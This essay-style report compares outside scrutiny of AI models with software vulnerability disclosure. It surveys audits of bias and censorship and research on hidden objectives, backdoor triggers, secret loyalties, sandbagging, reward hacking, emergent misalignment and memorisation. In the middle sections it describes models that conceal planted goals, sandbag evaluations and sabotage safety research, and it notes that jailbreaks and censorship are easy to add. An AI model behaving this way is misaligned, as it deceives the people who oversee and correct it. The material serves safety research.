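Someone who finds a flaw has to decide when to make it public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this decision with a vendor, who chooses when to release a patch, and a social planner, who sets a protected period after which the flaw becomes public. Waiting gives the vendor time to write the patch, but attackers may discover the flaw in the meantime. Because customers bear much of the damage, the vendor tends to patch more slowly than is best for society. The planner therefore shortens the protected period to get the vendor to patch sooner.

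The threat works only if the vendor can work faster. AI tools that find bugs may overwhelm the people who have to fix them. By Anderson's argument, if testers suddenly become more efficient, the software eventually returns to its previous level of reliability, but only after programmers fix many more bugs. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, may not have the time. According to Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, AI is flooding the mailing list that handles security flaws in the Linux kernel. Somebody has to read each report, reject the false ones and merge the duplicates before anything gets fixed, though the volume of reports doesn't show how many are genuine or how large the backlog of repairs has become. In a programme called Patch the Planet, the security firm Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but maintainers still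 have to check the fixes.

Open-source security fixes need checking because about 7% fail to close the hole completely, and nearly 5% harm the software in some other way. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because those who watch a project's public code may learn of a hole weeks or months before its developers announce it and users receive the patch.

Commey compares the protected period with a policy of giving selected defenders a new AI model before everyone else. The head start is useful only if those defenders finish deploying their protection before the model's public release and before adversaries get a comparable model elsewhere.

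### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compared publishing AI research with disclosing software flaws in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but they argue against assuming the same of AI research. The balance depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can understand it and deploy a fix. A software vendor can usually write and distribute a patch, but there is no equivalent patch to protect readers if someone publishes a better way to generate convincing false news stories.

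Inspecting an open-weight model is different from inspecting open-source software. A competent programmer who reached the right lines of OpenSSL could see that a check was missing. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so outsiders have to infer its flaws from experiments. An attacker can still compute jailbreaks from the weights without understanding why they work. Anderson's symmetry holds only if openness speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, and publishing weights may speed up attackers more.

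Repairs to a model are also harder to confine than repairs to software. Programmers can often fix a vulnerability by changing a few lines, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that security patches are more localised than other patches. A model's tendency to stereotype people, or to comply with a cleverly worded request, usually has no single location that a developer can edit. Retraining the model to remove the tendency may disturb other behaviour. Because there are so many possible prompts, jailbreaks probably resemble Anderson's million rare bugs, of which an attacker needs only one but a defender has to deal with nearly all.

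Old versions are a security problem in ordinary software too, because many users are slow to install patches. But the owner of an unpatched server is usually at risk from the flaw, and so has a reason to update. Someone who uses an open-weight model for fraud benefits from its weak safeguards and will keep the old weights on purpose.

In other cases the model has no flaw to repair. The ability to break into a company's network may also be useful to the company's own security staff, who would lose it if the developer removed it. Outside inspection can establish how strong the ability is and warn people to prepare, but the people who run the networks have to make the repairs.

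The comparison with software works better for harm caused by a model's flaws. Once someone tells a hospital that its model gives worse advice about women than about men, the hospital has much the same reason to install a fix as the owner of an unpatched server.

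## Discrimination and censorship found and reduced by outside audits

If more outside scrutiny reduces any kind of harm, it should reduce discrimination, because companies that use a biased model rarely want the bias and criminals can do little with a published description of it. Political censorship is also fairly safe to expose, but a developer may have trained it into the model on purpose and not want to remove it. Outsiders then have to remove it themselves, which usually requires the model's weights.

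### Three companies named in public

In 2017 several companies offered services that guessed whether a person was male or female from a photograph of their face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of them: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii.

Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They chose these countries partly because many of the legislators were women. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

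Overall, the services guessed wrong for about 6% to 12% of people, but they did so for 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Worse photographs from the African parliaments don't fully explain the gap. The South African portraits were about as sharp as the European ones, yet Microsoft's service got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African set wrong and made no mistakes with anyone else in it.

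The researchers disclosed their results much as security specialists disclose a software vulnerability. In December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper that named no companies, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its service, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

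| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |

All three companies from the first audit improved most for the group they had served worst, without getting worse for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, performed about as well as those three had a year earlier. This suggests that the whole industry had not simply improved at the same pace.

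However, Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so at least Kairos knew about the problem. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is more direct evidence that it had an effect.

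Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, the same as any customer. Their success is therefore evidence that broad access and publicity help, but not that open weights do. Thousands of developers could have run the same test, but someone had to think of the question, assemble the photographs and publish the results with the companies' names. Once the companies decided to act, they could repair the software on their own servers.

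### Whether the companies fixed more than the test

A company under pressure to do well on one test may improve its score without improving much else. This was harder for Megvii, Microsoft and IBM because they didn't have the researchers' photographs when they updated their services, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new version on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The figures differ at least partly because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

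Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police use the technology for. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the algorithms had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match is probably the more serious error, because it can put an innocent person under suspicion. The 2018 repairs hadn't fixed this problem across the industry.

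The repairs also created problems. To make its training data more varied, IBM compiled a dataset of faces from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this. Software that recognises everyone equally well is also more effective for surveillance.

Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. This can happen even when nobody is trying to cheat, as with language models that screen job applications.

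### Hiring bias that simple tests missed

Researchers usually test a hiring model for bias by giving it pairs of résumés that are identical except for names suggesting a different race or sex, and comparing how often it recommends an interview. Earlier studies had found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines whether the instruction still works when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write.

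The researchers tried four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple test, all four of their open-weight models recommended applicants from different groups at rates less than about two percentage points apart. Then they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the anti-bias instructions still in place, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. With details from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from about 2 points to 11. At that rate, among 1,000 equally qualified applicants of each race, the model would recommend about 110 more Black applicants than white ones.

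Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against Black or female applicants would have reported no problem.

The closed models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason in writing first removed the gap, but telling them to be highly selective brought it back. An employer could hardly predict the effects of such small changes in wording.

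Reading the models' explanations didn't help either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Removing names from applications doesn't reliably solve this, because models can infer race from other details. When the researchers removed the names but listed membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to comparable colleges with mostly white students.

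### A repair that needed the weights

An outsider can find all of these biases by querying a model, but the repair that worked best required Karvonen and Marks to change the model's internal activations. They located the directions in the activations that distinguish Black from white and male from female candidates. While the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This left much less information about race and sex to affect the model's output, however the prompt was worded.

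They applied this edit to Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's Gemma models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. They had found the directions using short artificial examples, but the edit also worked on real résumés and reduced the bias that came from college names. This is some evidence that it works beyond the cases used to build it.

The edit also lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1, and the smaller Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder edit, which erased the directions altogether, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

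Karvonen worked independently and Marks worked at Anthropic, so both were outsiders to the models they edited. Their experiment shows that outsiders who have a model's weights can develop and test a repair without waiting for the developer to act. They could measure bias in GPT-4o and Gemini but couldn't apply the same repair without the weights. The developers of those models have the weights and could apply it themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that fairer hiring software requires anyone to publish weights.

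This result comes from laboratory tests. The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the paper doesn't measure how many employers have used the edit. An employer who rents a closed model can't install it, and one who runs an open model has to learn that the problem exists. Stronger models have since replaced the 2024 and 2025 models tested, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current systems.

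### Political censorship in DeepSeek's R1

Soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, users reported that it avoided questions about Chinese politics. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) is one of the larger audits of this behaviour.

The researchers first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing collection of 1,156 sensitive questions about China was little help, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. Many asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. The team therefore took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They discarded questions that any of three American models treated as unsafe. From the rest, they kept those that R1 wouldn't answer properly, which left about 10,030 questions.

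In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to the Chinese government instead of refusing. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

The team selected these questions because they were censored, so the number of questions doesn't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, the team wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 of them. Censorship also varied by language. R1 censored 99.6% of the original questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. R1 would also summarise or translate articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship, so an auditor who tested only those tasks would have missed the censorship.

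Access to the weights let outsiders check whether the censorship was in the model itself or only in the company's online service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that put 646 sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, to R1 through DeepSeek's online service. Some requests produced an error message instead of an answer. That looks like a filter on the company's servers, but someone with access only to the online service can't easily tell a filter from the effects of the model's training. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted in the downloadable model. By contrast, the downloaded version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, while the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter.

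Outsiders also need ways to find avoided topics they haven't thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that writes the first words of a model's response so that the model continues with a list of subjects it avoids. The program then checks each subject by asking about it separately, and uses the confirmed ones to look for more. On a model whose developers had published its safety training data, it recovered 83% of the 36 topics the model had been trained to refuse, while asking the model directly for a list recovered 77%. The difference was larger on a DeepSeek model, where asking directly found none of the Chinese political topics.

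The program works only if the tester can write the start of the response. Anyone can do that with a downloaded model, and Anthropic allowed it for the closed Claude 3.5 Haiku, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's services didn't. The program also can't determine whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model learned it from its data.

The two audits got different results for one model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Rager and colleagues found that it refused every category of Chinese political topic they listed, but Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers. The teams used different questions and may have run the model with different settings. Because the weights are public, a third team can try both sets of questions to find out why the results differ.

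### Removing the censorship

Publicity worked on IBM and Microsoft because they wanted unbiased products. If DeepSeek censored R1 deliberately, exposing the censorship would give the company little reason to stop. Open weights matter more here because they let another company remove the censorship even if DeepSeek wants to keep it.

Within weeks of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity set out to remove its censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further to produce a version called R1 1776. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes a check on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, with people and language models judging the answers, and reports that the model reasoned as well as before.

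Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions, and it censored none of them. The repair was complete by that measure, but later tests found two problems.

One was accuracy. The team had found a way around the original R1's censorship, and compared its uncensored answers to 600 questions with those of R1 1776. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. One preferred the original R1's answers 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which one of the judges marked as false. The result needs some caution because the judges can make mistakes and the team was comparing Perplexity's model with its own method. The preference percentages also aren't error rates. But counting refusals can't detect the errors a model may still make on subjects it no longer refuses to discuss.

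The other problem appeared when Perplexity deployed a smaller version of the model. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision (quantisation) to save memory and computing costs. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 and found that the 8-bit version refused to discuss ten clusters of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision version would discuss. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving customers the 8-bit one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

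In this case an outside company, Perplexity, modified a model, other outsiders found that the modification had partly failed, and Perplexity repaired it. The case also shows that a test of one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave. At one point Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 listed twelve quantised versions and eleven further fine-tunes, each of which could behave differently.

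### Adding bias and censorship

The same access lets people make a model worse. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). When the added answers were all the same flat refusal, ten were enough to raise the rate to 98.5%. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so someone choosing a model by those scores would not notice the censorship. It also spread to other sensitive topics about China that the 30 examples hadn't covered.

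Adding censorship clearly takes little data. One experiment did it with 30 examples, while Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first experiment dealt with a single topic in a small model and Perplexity's dealt with about 300 topics in a model nearly a hundred times larger. The activation edit for hiring could probably be used to increase discrimination too, by moving every candidate towards one group instead of to the midpoint.

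Open weights probably add little risk of deliberate bias in many cases, because there are simpler ways to discriminate or censor than editing a model's activations. An employer can use a rule that rejects certain names or postcodes, and a government can filter a chatbot's output. The risk is greater when someone alters a model and passes it on as neutral, since its users have no reason to look for changes. An outsider who has the altered weights can at least compare them with the original.

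### People for whom nobody tests

Auditors tend to examine well-known products, and R1 was an obvious subject. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the model performed nearly as well as the leading reasoning models at a much lower cost, and that the reaction wiped $589 billion off NVIDIA's market value in one day. A model that a small company adapts for a few hundred employers attracts no such interest, though it may unfairly reject just as many applicants. Rejected applicants usually can't query the model or see how it treated anyone else.

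The material available for a test also limits who benefits. Naseh's team could build its test because journalists had spent years archiving articles deleted in China. The test would be hard to repeat for a country without such an archive. The team's questions came mainly from people writing in English on American websites, and machine-translating them into Korean or Farsi doesn't show what Koreans or Iranians would ask. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces into two sexes and two groups of skin types. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white and male with female candidates, and acknowledge that they didn't test age, disability, pregnancy or other ethnic groups.

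Outside audits may help some groups much more than others, as the earlier illustrative model can show. Suppose two groups each suffer 50 units of harm from a model's flaws. Each outsider has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw that affects the first group and a 0.05% chance for the second, and someone repairs every flaw found. After 230 outsiders have looked, harm to the first group has fallen to about 5 units, but harm to the second is still about 45. Total harm has halved, with about 90% of the reduction going to the first group.

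Official attention to bias also shifts. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the next edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left bias out. They meant the report to complement other bodies' work on fairness, so the omission doesn't show that they consider bias unimportant. Still, a government that uses the report to set its priorities will find less about bias in it.

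Laws can require audits of products that researchers would never choose to study. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An audit's results depend on its test conditions, though. All four open models that Karvonen and Marks studied would have looked nearly unbiased in an audit that used bare résumés and told the models to be fair.

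## Hidden behaviour found by studying open models from the inside

The audits of hiring models and of R1 could find only problems that their test prompts brought out. Researchers with a model's weights can also look inside it for traces of behaviour that nobody thought to test, an approach called interpretability research. Open weights let outsiders do this without the developer's permission, but it is less clear that they learn more this way than by questioning the model.

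### Reading a concept from activations

One common method starts from a contrast. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model represents formal language. The researcher gives the model many pairs of texts that differ mainly in formality and records its activations at one layer, which form a list of several thousand numbers. Subtracting the average for the informal texts from the average for the formal ones gives a direction:

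v = mean(h_formal) − mean(h_informal),

where h is the list of activations. New text whose activations lie further along v is probably more formal.

The direction may instead track something that accompanies formality, such as longer sentences. To check, the researcher uses steering, which adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding v makes the output more formal and subtracting it makes the output less formal, the direction affects behaviour. A careful test also steers along random directions, because a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output. Karvonen and Marks used a related edit against hiring bias.

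The method works only for concepts the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit. It is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

Both methods require recording a model's activations, and steering also requires changing them while the model runs. Users can do neither through a chat window. A developer could offer both through a special interface, but outsiders would then depend on the tools it chose to provide. Researchers can also share tools for open models. Google has published sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, and the company Goodfire has done so for two of Meta's Llama models, so later teams don't have to train their own.

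### A model with a planted secret

An audit of an ordinary model can't show what the auditors missed, because nobody has a full list of the model's hidden behaviours. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore planted a hidden behaviour in a model themselves. They trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of the biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable.

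Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, three had the weights and the training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, which turned up the synthetic documents.

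This result suggests that deep access helps, but it doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the same three teams also had the data. One team's failure is also very little evidence about what black-box auditors can do.

Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game, which allowed many more attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other tasks. Anthropic also used such agents in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.

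Outsiders could not repeat the original game because they didn't have the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) publishes a copy built from Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data. Some results carried over poorly. For example, one black-box technique is to ask for a third-person account of the assistant's odd habits. It revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of attempts on the original, but almost never worked on the copy once the team had trained it not to confess.

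Looking inside the copy was more informative. One feature in Goodfire's sparse autoencoder activated wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance by recommending a film for no reason. But the feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether auditors who didn't already know about the hidden behaviour would have recognised the feature as a clue.

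A simpler approach compares the model before and after fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* looks for words to which the two versions assign different probabilities. On the auditing-game model, these words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the planted biases. The method requires both versions, so it suits modified copies of open models better than a closed model whose developer keeps earlier versions private.

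### Whether looking inside beats asking

In one broad comparison of auditing tools, questioning the model had the advantage. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator examined every version 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt.

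With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools added a second AI model that wrote many varied inputs for the target. The success rate was 51.6% when the second model wrote opening words for the target's response, 53.2% when it wrote prompts that made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and 58.0% when it wrote plain text for the target to continue without chat formatting.

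Tools that used the models' internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered success by about four percentage points. Steering towards honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3% overall. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating those faults.

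Internals did help with particular behaviours. On one of the models biased against regulating AI, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 when it could try many generated response openings. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use what its tools revealed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, yet the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same internals.

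The term "black-box" is a little misleading here, because all three winning tools require control over the exact text that the model continues. Rager and colleagues needed similar control to find censored topics, and several commercial services didn't offer it. Someone who has downloaded a model always has this control, so they can use better black-box methods than most customers of a closed model.

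Inspecting a model's internals may matter more when its own explanations are wrong. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten of its attributes. Some versions learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned a false one. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

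When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each attribute influences the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that its output carries about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions and the explanation. If I is 0.005, for example, the gain cannot exceed five percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the model would have revealed under questioning adds nothing.

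*How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often black-box audits succeeded. Black-box audits therefore work best on the easier cases, where the model states its bias.

Deep access can also help repair a fault that auditors can't reliably detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Auditors had to distinguish two models that sandbagged, or performed below their real ability on tests, from three harmless models with distracting habits. Using prompts and activation probes, they classified one of the five correctly. When they could also fine-tune the models, they got two right, which is still worse than guessing. Yet training on a single correct answer restored the full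 performance of both sandbaggers, which makes it a promising repair. It was a poor test for sandbagging because it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

Researchers planted the problems in all these models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results vary with how researchers plant a behaviour, and that nobody knows whether a tool's success carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training, which would make the planted cases too easy.

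### Triggers

Some hidden behaviour appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word or situation. DeepSeek's R1 appears to have such triggers. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with severe security flaws in 19% of cases under ordinary conditions, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that has no bearing on the programming.

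CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the difference. CrowdStrike suggested that the behaviour might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it. CrowdStrike could measure the problem with prompts alone, but someone first had to think of putting politics into a programming test.

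Planted triggers are harder to find because whoever plants them can train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. In the right circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme action on that politician's behalf about 70% of the time. Five standard black-box techniques found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts.

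Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read random samples found harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms at that level. Outsiders can rarely run this check, because few developers of open models publish their training data.

Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box methods on these models, so their result doesn't show that access to the weights would have been enough. They cite earlier work in which simple probes on a model's activations detected a different kind of planted trigger, which had survived safety training. It's still unclear whether such probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

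### From insecure code to general hostility

CrowdStrike said one possible explanation for R1's behaviour was an effect that outside researchers had discovered earlier in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that didn't produce the effect: training on secure code, and on insecure code requested for teaching purposes.

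Betley's team didn't need GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, but open models made emergent misalignment cheaper to study. The effect was weak in the smaller models the team tried. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that later researchers produced it consistently in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields.

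Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result but found the effect "far from universal" across twelve open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They count only two of the twelve as clear cases. The choice of training data may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code.

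OpenAI staff, who had the weights, gave the first detailed explanation of what happens inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and found that ten had a strong effect on misalignment.

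In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the internal feature most strongly linked to misalignment corresponds to what the paper calls a toxic persona. A persona is a type of person that a model can act like because of the text it learned from. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in versions fine-tuned on bad answers. The likely explanation is that training on bad answers strengthens a villainous character the model has already learned, which then affects its answers on every subject. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features associated with being a helpful assistant become weaker during the same training.

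Outsiders could check this explanation only on open models, and it held up fairly well. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Strengthening a single feature in one Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their harmful training produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the promising features they selected caused misalignment, and how much a feature increased during training didn't predict its effect. They also wanted to trace the features back to the text the models had learned from, but the developers hadn't disclosed it, so they used a public collection of a million web documents instead.

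### Repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues found that further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of preventing such misalignment during training and found drawbacks in all of them. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour, for instance, also stopped it from learning some harmless tasks. The best overall results came from mixing in ordinary examples to which a misaligned model would assign particularly low probability.

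The commercial developer Anthropic adopted a countermeasure called inoculation prompting within the year. This method adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, so the model learns the behaviour as a response to the instruction instead of as a general trait. Anthropic needed such a method for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model that had learned to cheat also began sabotaging safety research. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in programming work.

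*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in training its production models. The paper is also the strongest criticism of the available repairs. The team, which includes four of the people who discovered emergent misalignment, tested three countermeasures and found that each could leave misalignment that appears only in situations resembling the original training.

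In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Both models looked nearly normal on the standard questions, but when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples had the same weakness. The 200-example repair may have it too, because OpenAI's team tested it mainly on ordinary prompts. Even GPT-4.1 trained on the control data, which was insecure code for teaching purposes, became misaligned when the evaluation prompts mentioned education.

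Inoculation prompting failed in a similar way. The training instruction, and even harmless instructions with a similar form, could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found less misalignment when the training more closely resembled Anthropic's, but it didn't disappear. They did not test Anthropic's production models, so how much remains there is unknown. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that none of the prompts tested gave a clean reduction after training on realistic examples of cheating.

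Some newer methods may do better. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixes a model's reports about itself into the training data. The method outperformed inoculation prompting, and combining the two made misalignment less likely to return under similar prompts.

The first two premises of the argument for scrutiny held very well in this case. Outsiders found a serious flaw and published it, and developers took it up within months. The third premise held only in part, and it took further outside testing to show that.

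### Memorised books and personal data

Language models sometimes store passages of their training text word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose personal information. An outsider with the weights can calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a given passage by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token (a word or word fragment). A 50-token passage has an even chance of being reproduced if the probabilities average about 98.6%. An outsider who sees only finished answers has to sample repeatedly, and would need about 100 attempts on average to see a passage that has a 1% chance of appearing.

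A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. It had at least an even chance of reproducing fifty-fragment excerpts from about 42% of the book. Personal data can leak in the same way. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early open model, and some contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

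These measurements can lead a developer to remove duplicates or private records before training its next model. They do less to protect people whose details are already in published weights, because the same calculation helps anyone who wants to extract those details.

### Findings that also weaken safeguards

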